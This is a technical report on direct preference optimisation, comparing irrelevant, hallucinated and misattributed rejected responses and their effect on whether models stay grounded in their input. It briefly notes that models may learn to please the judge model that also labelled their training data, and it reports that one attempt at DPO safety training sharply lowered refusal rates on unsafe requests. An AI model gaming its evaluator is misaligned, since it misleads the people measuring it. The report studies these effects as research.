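# Irrelevant and hallucinated rejected responses in direct preference optimisation: how the choice affects grounding

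## Background: preference pairs, the DPO loss and what it means to be grounded

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers usually train a separate reward model on human comparisons and then optimise the language model against its scores.

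Developers also use DPO to make models keep to their input, for instance to summarise a report without inventing figures or to describe a video without adding people. "Input" here means the prompt plus any document, table, image, audio or video that the answer should be based on. To train a model this way, developers have to decide what the rejected answers should look like. They could be fluent answers about something else, or plausible answers containing a claim that the input does not support.

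### From token probabilities to preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out for text in general. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25, its probability is 0.09. Such products shrink quickly (200 tokens at 0.9 each come to less than one in a billion), so the usual practice is to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

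$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the input, y the answer, y_t its t-th token and y_{<t} the tokens before that one. The formula is the same for other media. For example, *VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a DPO method for video models, uses it with a video alongside the text prompt. The score measures how likely the model is to produce an answer, not whether the input supports it.

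Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step after pretraining, raises the log-probability, token by token, of example answers the developer has collected. Lambert notes that the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. The resulting model reliably responds in the right format.

Supervised fine-tuning is a weak way to teach a model to stay with its source, because the training data contain only answers to imitate and none to avoid. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) argues that training a summariser to maximise the likelihood of reference summaries word by word does not necessarily reward faithfulness, and that a text inconsistent with the document can still have a fairly high likelihood. For example, a summary with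 one wrong name matches the correct summary at every token before the name.

According to Lambert, preference training adjusts whole responses where fine-tuning adjusts single tokens, and it adds negative feedback, meaning examples of what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues give a practical reason for using it, which is that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) directly compares DPO with fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. For two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, win rates on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark were between 4.7 and 16.8 per cent after DPO, and between 0.3 and 2.9 per cent after fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. Fine-tuning on both answers in each pair did worse still. As the paper suggests, some of the gap between DPO and fine-tuning is probably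 due to the dataset, which its compilers built for comparisons and not for imitation.

### The DPO loss

For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The symbols are as follows.

- y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected response. Both answer the same input x.
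- π_θ is the model in training, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. It is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning.
- ρ(y) is the log-ratio of an answer y: the logarithm of its probability now divided by its probability at the start, which equals the difference between the two logarithms. It is positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if it has become less so.
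- β is a positive number that the developer sets, often about 0.1.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The quantity inside the sigmoid, β times the difference between the two log-ratios, is the margin, and DPO training increases it. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the margin is zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that later the chosen log-ratio is +2 and the rejected one is −8. With β at 0.1, the margin is 1.0 and the loss has fallen to about 0.31.

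If the log-ratios are instead −5 and −15, the margin is still 1.0 and the loss is still 0.31, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. Yet the chosen response has become roughly 150 times less probable. Lambert describes this as a common outcome of DPO in practice. Both probabilities fall, the rejected one further, and the lost probability goes to other text, possibly text that appears in neither answer. This is called preference displacement, and Lambert adds that its exact effect is not well known. It is a concern for grounding because a growing margin does not guarantee that the grounded answer has become more likely. The margin also determines a weight between 0 and 1 on the pair's gradient, which shrinks as the margin grows, so the pair affects the model less.

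The formula follows from two assumptions. The first is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which every answer has a score r and the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂). The second is that the ideal model maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times its divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, in which the ideal model assigns each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Z(x) depends only on the input, which the two answers share, so it cancels, leaving σ of the margin. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A larger β means a larger penalty on divergence, and no separate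 reward model is necessary because the log-ratios replace its scores.

### Grounded is not the same as true

An answer is grounded if the input supports every claim in it. Many papers call such an answer "faithful". A factual answer agrees with the world, whatever the input contains. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) makes the same distinction, treating an output that is inconsistent with its source as unfaithful even if it is correct.

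*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the input states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. That answer is true but not grounded, whereas 2001 would have been grounded but false. Whoever asked the question may well prefer the true answer, but someone who needs to know what the document says, perhaps to correct it, needs the grounded one.

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) give a harder case in *SCOPE*, where they train models to describe tables in words. Their sample record describes a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough, a diagnosis of pneumonia and the treatment "antibiotics". One possible output says he received amoxicillin. Duong and colleagues class it as factual but unfaithful, because amoxicillin is a common antibiotic for pneumonia but the record does not name it. "Factual" is a generous label, since the record does not show which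 antibiotic this patient took. The error matters because it reads well and a doctor would find it plausible, so only a comparison with the record exposes it.

Maynez and colleagues observed that the field had no consensus on whether such additions are faults, and they defended summaries that add background knowledge, provided it is correct. However, when their annotators checked unsupported additions against Wikipedia and web search, they found more than 90 per cent to be wrong. The summarisers were small by present standards and later models encode far more knowledge, so that figure is best read as evidence about 2020 systems.

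An intrinsic error contradicts the input, as in the Google example. An extrinsic error adds something that the input neither confirms nor refutes, as in the *SCOPE* example. Duong and colleagues use the terms this way, as does this report, but others define them differently, which makes results awkward to compare. Maynez and colleagues counted any misuse of material from the document as intrinsic, such as calling Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article mentions both him and the mayoralty but does not connect them that way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts both contradictions of the input and unsupported additions to it as intrinsic, and keeps "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces these changes in definition and adopts the *HalluLens* usage.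 The amoxicillin answer is an extrinsic error as this report uses the term, but *HalluLens* would class it as intrinsic.

How often a model makes each kind of error depends heavily on the text it was trained to imitate. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark errors in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The summaries came from four systems and the BBC's journalists. Counting only words that all three annotators marked, between 17 and 20 per cent of each system's summaries contained an intrinsic error, and between 63 and 72 per cent contained an extrinsic one. The journalists' figures were 7 and 73 per cent. The journalists added things they knew that were not in the article, and systems trained on their summaries learned to add information without having that knowledge. Preference pairs carry the same risk, because DPO will reward the addition if the chosen response goes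 beyond the input.

### How researchers measure grounding

Entailment is the oldest automatic measure still in use. A classifier trained on pairs of sentences estimates the probability that the answer follows from the document. Maynez and colleagues found that these scores tracked human ratings of faithfulness moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.43, against 0.16 to 0.20 for ROUGE, the standard count of words shared with a reference summary. They also pointed out that a model can get a perfect score by copying the document's first sentence, which always follows from the document but may tell the reader nothing useful.

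Statement-by-statement checking is now a common alternative. A second language model, the judge, splits the answer into separate claims and looks for support for each. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) reports the share of claims that the sources support. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) has its judge label every claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information, and the last two labels correspond closely to intrinsic and extrinsic errors. It counts an answer as a failure if even one claim lacks support, so an answer with nineteen supported claims and one invented one would fail, although it would score 95 per cent under the first scheme.

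*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) also applies the strict rule, although its judges give one verdict on the whole response. Its grounding test, which *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced, asks for long answers about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Vague answers do not count as accurate even when nothing in them is wrong. In one example, the request was for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report, and the disqualified response essentially said that wind is clean and renewable but has some challenges.

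The judges make many mistakes. On 320 responses that people had also rated, the two judge models selected for the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of about 65, where 100 would be perfect agreement with the human ratings. On the ungrounded responses alone, they scored 46 and 50. If one such judge scores two trained models two or three points apart, that is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better grounded.

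Grounding in images, audio and video can be tested without a judge by asking yes/no questions about things that are absent. If a model says there is a dog in a picture without one, it has made an error. A model that always answers "no" would pass, so the test also needs questions about things that are present. These reveal false denials, where the model calls something absent or unanswerable although the input contains it. *HalluLens* has a similar test for text, which asks about invented entities such as a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, but it checks what a model makes up from memory, not how it treats an input.

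### What a pair teaches

The DPO loss uses none of these measures. It is computed from an input, two answers and their probabilities under two models, and it doesn't identify which words made the rejected answer worse. What the model learns therefore depends on how the two answers differ, and can affect its output well beyond those two answers.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO can teach a model the direction of the difference between two answers ("more headings") rather than the content of the better one ("three headings"). The experiment used a deliberately trivial property, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially produced 5.9 on average. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading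 answers as rejected raised it to 81.1, with the model turning almost every word into a heading. Swapping the labels lowered the average to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

Bold headings are easy to learn, and this experiment used one small model. The effect was much weaker when the responses in a pair differed in general quality instead of formatting. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2, so the direction of the change still matched the direction of the quality difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

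In the pneumonia example, the chosen response is "a 45-year-old man with a cough due to pneumonia is given antibiotics". A rejected response about a football match differs from it in subject, vocabulary and nearly everything else. If the rejected response instead replaces "antibiotics" with "amoxicillin", only one word differs, and the right word can be identified only by checking the record. DPO can train on either pair and widen the margin on both. This report examines which type of rejected response, alone or combined with the other, produces a model that keeps more closely to its input.

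## Kinds of rejected response and how they are made

The three main kinds of rejected response differ in how they relate to the input. An irrelevant response has nothing to do with the input. A hallucinated response is about the input but states something that the input contradicts or does not contain. A misattributed response cites something that is in the input, but the cited material does not support the conclusion drawn from it.

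The patient record from Duong and colleagues, which mentions a cough, pneumonia and antibiotics, can illustrate all three kinds. Suppose a model is asked what is wrong with the patient and how he is being treated. A report of a football match would be irrelevant. An answer that he is given amoxicillin, which the record does not mention, would be hallucinated. The answer "The patient is 45, which shows that his cough is due to pneumonia" would be misattributed. The record contains his age, cough and pneumonia, and the conclusion is correct, but being 45 is not evidence of pneumonia.

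The misattributed response is, strictly speaking, also ungrounded, because "which shows that" is itself an unsupported claim. It still merits a separate category because a checker that only looked up each fact in the record would find no error. The category applies only to answers that give reasons, since a plain description of the patient draws no conclusion.

Human annotators make a similar distinction between unsupported and irrelevant content. *HALO* (2026) evaluates proactive agents, which offer help without waiting for a request. Its annotators rejected 3,575 of 8,000 responses and recorded a problem other than timing or intensity for 1,000 of those rejected, most often "unsupported evidence" (503) or "irrelevant action" (291). Each response has only one such category, so the counts do not show how often the two problems occur together.

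### Conflicting labels

Published datasets use other names for these kinds of response, and "relevant" is particularly confusing. Huang and colleagues give each video question two rejected answers. They call an answer "relevant" if it is about the video but gets details wrong, such as the action or the order of events, and "irrelevant" if it is entirely unrelated to the video.

Chaubey, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *AVERE*, train models to explain the emotions of people in short clips. Their "video-relevant" rejected response attributes the emotion to a real detail of the clip that does not explain it. Their "emotion-relevant" rejected response attributes it to an invented cue that would fit the emotion. For a clip of a frustrated young person, the chosen response mentions furrowed eyebrows and an open mouth, the video-relevant response mentions the person's dark top, and the emotion-relevant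 response mentions clenched fists and a scowl.

Duong and colleagues apply a third set of labels to individual statements rather than whole answers. The table shows how the definitions correspond.

| This report | Huang and colleagues | Chaubey and colleagues | Duong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "irrelevant" | "completely irrelevant" | "other" (irrelevant statement) |
| Hallucinated | "relevant" | "emotion-relevant" | "incorrect" or "not checkable" |
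| Misattributed | no separate label | "video-relevant" | no separate label |

The data do not always fit the definitions. One question in Huang and colleagues' paper is about what a woman does after opening a bottle. In the chosen response, she takes a sip, and in the "irrelevant" response, she pours the contents into a glass. Pouring is a plausible answer about the right woman and bottle, so by the definitions above it is hallucinated. Another "irrelevant" response has someone covering a container with an umbrella, when the question was what the person poured into it. In practice, the label seems to mean that the answer mentions an object or event that is not in the video.

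The "completely irrelevant" responses that Chaubey and colleagues tested have a similar problem. For questions about sound or images, they instructed the model writing these responses to explain the correct emotion with a cue that was not in the clip. They asked for an answer irrelevant to the question only when the question was whether sound and picture agreed, and the output format they specified for those questions had no field for one. Most of these responses are therefore probably closer to hallucinated than irrelevant. When either paper compares "irrelevant" responses with others, part of the comparison may be between less and more plausible hallucinations.

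### Hard cases

A response counts as hallucinated if it includes a statement that is missing from the patient record, even a true one such as "pneumonia is an infection of the lungs". Using such responses as the rejected ones will teach the model to leave out background knowledge, which is appropriate for transcribing medical records but perhaps not for explaining them to patients.

A generic answer, such as "The record describes a patient's condition and treatment", belongs to none of the three kinds because the record supports it. It is a bad answer because it would be accurate for almost any patient record, so it tells the reader nothing specific about this patient. Rejecting it teaches the model to be specific, which is useful but different from grounding.

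A correct answer to a different question may also be grounded. If the question is about the treatment and the answer is "the patient is 45", the answer is about the right record and the record supports it, but it does not answer the question. The same sentence would be irrelevant if it came from a question about another patient and had no connection with this record.

A refusal such as "I don't know" makes no claim about the input, so whether to reject it depends on whether the question is answerable. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes an entry in a contest that awarded one point for a correct answer and deducted one for a wrong answer. For questions that its system could answer, the team used "I don't know" as the rejected response. For the others, the team used "I don't know" as the chosen response and a hallucinated answer as the rejected one. A false denial such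 as "The record does not mention any treatment" counts as hallucinated because it makes a claim that the record contradicts.

One unsupported claim is enough to make an answer hallucinated, even if only one word is wrong. However, DPO treats the whole amoxicillin answer as rejected, even though most of its words are correct. *HII-DPO* (2026), a method for models that describe images, deals with this by selecting pairs of answers that begin identically and then differ in one sentence. The chosen sentence is accurate, and the rejected one names at least one object that is not in the picture.

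The boundary between hallucinated and irrelevant responses is gradual. Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a table that lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, in office from December 1874. They produced increasingly bad descriptions of the table by adding more noise while the model was writing. With little noise, a description calls him the "19th and final" governor, which is clearly hallucinated. With a lot of noise, a description is about a discovery by a Japanese amateur astronomer, which is clearly irrelevant. A description between these two is about "Danielle Hatcher Chamberlain", a senator who became governor of Mississippi. A workable test is whether the response fits its input better than it would fit a random input from the same dataset. By that test the Mississippi description is still hallucinated, because its subject shares a surname and an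 office with the man in the table.

### How developers produce rejected responses

The easiest method is to swap answers between inputs, so that the chosen response to one input becomes the rejected response to another. This requires no annotators or second model, and the rejected responses are as fluent as the chosen ones because they are the same texts. Huang and colleagues swap the inputs instead, so that the rejected input is an unrelated video from the same training batch.

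Swapped answers are nearly always irrelevant, so they can usually be identified by subject alone. But if a dataset has several questions about each document, an answer swapped between two questions about the same document may still be grounded in it. A developer can avoid this by swapping only between documents, though a short answer such as "yes" may still happen to be correct.

A second method is to have another model edit the chosen response. This can produce any of the three kinds, but it requires at least one call to a capable model for each pair. Chaubey and colleagues started from two existing collections of emotion-labelled clips and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, for the following steps.

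1. Gemini described the sound and the picture of each clip separately.
2. It tried to infer the emotion from each description alone. Clips for which neither description was sufficient dropped out.
3. It wrote multiple-choice questions about the remaining clips.
4. It rewrote the options as one chosen response and several rejected ones. The instructions were to keep the same tone and length, and not to reveal that an invented cue was absent.

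This produced 41,687 preference samples. In the last step, Gemini worked from the descriptions, not the clips, so a cue it invented could actually be in the clip if the description had missed it. The rejected responses can also echo the instructions. Chaubey and colleagues had asked for cues "generally associated with" the emotion, and one rejected response mentions "loud expressive crying, typically associated with sadness". A model might learn to avoid phrases like this instead of checking whether anyone is crying.

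Human checking reduces such errors but is expensive. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite questions and answers from 14 existing datasets. Two PhD students then independently annotated each video, and the team discarded samples on which the two disagreed. The resulting dataset has about 7,200 pairs, less than a fifth as many as the *AVERE* set. As the bottle example shows, this checking did not ensure that "irrelevant" responses were unrelated to the video.

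For tasks with structured answers, developers can create rejected responses by editing correct answers according to rules. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) has models compare two narratives and extract the parts that agree, conflict or appear in only one of them. When an edited answer is necessary, the paper replaces correct items with wrong ones from the same two narratives, not from unrelated examples. A passage on which the narratives agree can, for example, be listed as a conflict. This is essentially misattribution, since the passage is real but does not show a conflict. Replacing items rather than adding or removing them also makes the length of the answer less informative. The method takes few resources, but it requires an existing correct list of items for each input.

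The remaining option is to collect mistakes that a model makes without being told to. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* first collects outputs from a weaker model, Llama-3.2-1B, and excludes those that are correct, empty or very different in size from the right answer. If no suitable mistake is left, it uses editing instead, and it drops the case if editing also fails.

Other developers sample from the model they are training, so the rejected responses contain mistakes that this model actually makes. The main drawback is that many samples are unusable. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after them. Sampling five responses for each of 880 inputs, or 4,400 in total, produced only 559 pairs. Each pair requires a correct and an incorrect verdict on the same input, so an input produces no pairs if the model gets it right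 in all five samples or wrong in all five.

The developer also needs a way to recognise mistakes. *Q-Reflector* compares the final verdict with a known label but does not score the explanation, and it notes that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation. A chosen response may therefore reach the right conclusion from the wrong evidence. *HII-DPO* uses a synonym dictionary to find the objects named in an answer, which on its own would not catch a wrong colour or action. Duong and colleagues considered their own model's mistakes the ideal source of rejected responses, but judged automatic detection too unreliable and generated artificial mistakes instead.

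### Mislabelled pairs

All of these methods produce some pairs in which the rejected response is no worse than the chosen one, or is wrong in a different way from the one intended. Chaubey and colleagues measured how often this happened in 1,000 randomly selected samples, using 90 paid participants and at least three annotators per sample, but did not check the rest of the training data.

| Type of response (1,000 of each) | Confirmed by a majority | Confirmed by at least one annotator |
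|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 912 | 967 |
| Misattributed | 895 | 923 |
| Hallucinated | 856 | 912 |

If the rate for hallucinated responses holds across the whole dataset, about 6,000 hallucinated responses lack majority support. Some of these may be fine, since people can reasonably disagree about whether a scowl is visible. The 88 chosen responses without majority support are arguably more worrying, because DPO trains the model to favour whatever they contain.

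General preference datasets contain clearer errors. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a dataset based on UltraFeedback. The task was to classify a text by replying with only a category number. Both responses begin with the correct number, 13. The rejected one adds a short explanation, while the chosen one continues with a long series of further problems and solutions, many of them wrong and beyond what was asked. *RE-PO* estimates how likely each label is to be correct and reduces the influence of doubtful pairs. It gave this label a confidence of about 0.04.

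Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, reverse such pairs instead. Their method, F-DPO, gives each response a label h, which is 0 if the response is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. For each pair it computes

$$\Delta h = h_r - h_c$$

where c and r stand for the chosen and rejected responses. If Δh is −1, the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, so F-DPO swaps them. Otherwise it leaves the order alone. After the swaps, Δh is 1 for pairs with a factual chosen response and a hallucinated rejected one, and 0 for pairs in which both are factual or both are hallucinated.

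F-DPO also changes the loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r) - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big)$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss when Δh is 0. When Δh is 1, the model has to separate the two responses by a further λ before the loss becomes small. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, this subtracts 10 from the margin, so the pair's gradient weight starts at almost 1 instead of 0.5 and stays high until the original margin approaches 10.

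The training data came from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the responses, and a language model made more hallucinated responses by inserting two or three errors into correct answers. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 had a Δh of 1, 15,000 had two factual responses and 10,000 had two hallucinated responses. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10 for factuality, and any answer that scored below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates in per cent for the five models on which Chaduvula and colleagues tested the two changes separately.

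| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with swaps | DPO with λ | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

Ordinary DPO made four of these five models worse than before training. Swapping the mislabelled pairs lowered the rate for every model, by 2 to 6 points compared with DPO. The λ term generally had a larger effect, although for Gemma-2-9B the swaps alone worked best. The λ-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three of the paper's measures, which may be a copying error.

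Two smaller models were included only in the full comparison. F-DPO improved Llama-3.2-1B from 43.2 to 30.0 per cent, but left Gemma-2-2B worse than with no training, at 11.6 per cent instead of 9.8. Most of these figures come from single runs. For Llama-3.2-1B, Chaduvula and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and F-DPO's advantage over DPO was much larger than the variation between runs.

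Pairs with two hallucinated responses are a concern for grounding, because DPO makes one hallucination more likely relative to the other. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend keeping these pairs, citing Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate of 0.8 per cent with them and 2.4 per cent without. But Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B did slightly better without them, so the case for keeping them is weak.

The gains may also be smaller elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so F-DPO may partly have taught the other models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, though its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of outputs (r = 0.8). On AlpacaEval, a separate set of prompts, none of the seven models' hallucination rates changed by more than two points, and three rose slightly.

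More importantly, F-DPO's labels are based on factual truth rather than support from a source. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer from the question and answer alone, without a source document, and was instructed to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated too. The generic answer about the patient record would therefore receive the same label as an invented diagnosis, while the statement that pneumonia is a lung infection could be labelled factual. To use the swapping rule for grounding, a developer would need labels based on whether the input supports each response.

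*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) has a labelling scheme closer to this. If the source text can answer the question, the scheme compares two responses first on whether they attempt an answer, then on faithfulness to the source, then on correctness and finally on completeness. The first difference decides the label, so a faithful but incorrect answer beats a correct one that the source does not support. If the source cannot answer the question, the only criterion is whether the response abstains. Dropping ties left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons. Because the scheme records which criterion decided each pair, a developer can see how much of the dataset is about grounding.

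Labels of this kind are expensive, and some methods try to do without them. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the margin during training to estimate whether a pair is correctly labelled, reversed or a tie, and adjusts the pair's training signal accordingly. Averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, models trained this way won 60.5 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the next best method won 55.5 per cent. The model could reinforce its own mistakes, although Cho and colleagues report that the method remained stable in tests for this. The risk could be greater for grounding, because the model often already assigns a high probability to plausible inventions. Win rates against DPO also do not measure whether answers stay faithful to their input.

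## What the DPO gradient does with an easy and a plausible rejected response

DPO applies the same loss function to every pair, whether the rejected response is a football report or a patient summary with the wrong drug. The two kinds of response still affect the model differently because they produce different gradients. Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and the gradient determines the direction and size of that change.

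### The gradient for one pair

Let m be the margin, so that the loss for one pair is −log σ(m). The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model never changes, so the gradient of a log-ratio ρ(y) is the same as the gradient of the trained model's log-probability for y, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\,\rho(y_c) - \nabla_\theta\,\rho(y_r)\big]$$

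Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets makes the chosen response more probable and the second makes the rejected response less probable. The factor σ(−m), the gradient weight, scales both terms equally. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the model can degenerate when this weight is removed.

At the first step, every pair has a weight of 0.5, because the margin measures only the change from the reference model and so starts at zero. This is true even when the rejected response is an irrelevant one that the model would almost never write.

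Two rejected responses with equal weights can still produce different updates. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) calculate how strongly a single token affects the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For a token with probability p, the absolute changes add up to 2(1 − p), which is 0.2 when p is 0.9 and 1.98 when p is 0.01. The opening words of a football report are very improbable after a question about a patient, so DPO initially pushes harder against them than against the opening words of a plausible wrong answer. The effect is weaker later in the report, where each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it.

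### How the weights separate

The weights diverge once the log-ratios start to move. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the chosen log-ratio stays at 0.

| Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| −20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| −60 | 6 | 0.0025 |

For a 100-token irrelevant response to reach −60, each token only has to fall to about 55 per cent of its original probability on average.

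The margin has much less room to grow when a hallucinated response differs from the chosen one in a single word. The words before the altered one are the same in both answers and follow the same text, so their log-ratios cancel. Nearly all of the margin has to come from the altered word and any effect it has on the words after it. A difference of 5 in the log-ratios already makes "amoxicillin" about 150 times less probable relative to "antibiotics". A difference of 60 would require a factor of about 10²⁶.

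Hallucinated pairs therefore tend to keep their influence longer. If a batch contains one pair at −5 and another at −60, the first has more than 99 per cent of their combined weight.

Some preference losses have no reference model, so a pair with an improbable rejected response starts with a low weight. SimPO, one of the methods that Dutulescu and colleagues compare with their own, scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Its margin is β times the difference between the two averages, minus a constant γ. In their comparison β was 10 and γ was 3. Suppose the average is −0.5 for the chosen response, −0.7 for a hallucinated one and −1.5 for an irrelevant one. Before any training, the hallucinated pair has a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73, while the irrelevant pair has a margin of 7 and a weight of 0.0009, so it would contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

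The model can also learn different things from the two kinds of pair. It can reject the football report just by recognising whether an answer is about the input, which most models can already do. But it has to check whether a particular detail is in the record to reject the amoxicillin answer for the right reason. The model may therefore have learned nothing about checking details by the time the irrelevant pair's weight has fallen to 0.0025.

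Irrelevant rejected responses may still have some use early on. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the probability that a model assigns to an answer from the training set when given a different question. This probability kept rising during supervised fine-tuning, although more slowly than that of the correct answer. They suggest that this is one way fine-tuning causes hallucination, since the model may answer one question with material from another. Using a response from another input as the rejected response directly counters this.

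### Near-copies and likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied "likelihood displacement", in which the chosen response becomes less likely even though the loss falls. This is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

In their simplest experiment, models of 1 to 8 billion parameters responded to a statement with a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". After supervised fine-tuning, each model trained with DPO on just one prompt. When OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

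The model chooses a token by comparing an internal vector, the hidden state, with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. For a one-token pair, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, which in this case is their negative meaning. Moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's probability more than the chosen token's.

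The amoxicillin pair is close to this case because everything before the altered word cancels. "Antibiotics" and "amoxicillin" are related words, so DPO could make both less probable and a third treatment more probable. Razin and colleagues did not test grounding, so it is unclear how often this would happen with edited summaries.

For longer answers, they propose a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

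$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

S_c and S_r are the sums of the model's hidden states over the chosen and rejected responses, and the angle brackets denote their inner product. According to their analysis, the probability of the chosen response should fall more when the score is higher. They tested this by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Groups with higher scores always had larger falls, and in groups with low scores the chosen responses became more probable.

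Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback, although earlier work had suggested it would. Most UltraFeedback pairs contain answers that different models wrote independently, so this is a weak test of pairs in which an editor has changed one word.

Under this formula, the score is close to 0 when the two responses are nearly identical, because S_r is close to S_c. An irrelevant response of the same length will usually have a negative score, because its hidden states are less similar to those of the chosen response, so it should carry less risk. But Razin and colleagues found that the hidden states of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a much longer rejected response can have a high score whatever its subject. In UltraFeedback, the rejected response was often the longer one in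 high-scoring pairs. Keeping rejected responses no longer than chosen ones is therefore a simple precaution.

Swapping answers between inputs also makes each reused answer the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another. The same analysis shows that a chosen response loses more probability when this happens.

The most serious failure in the paper came from an attempt to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. The researchers sampled two answers per request from each model and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70 per cent of requests both answers were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted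 CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead.

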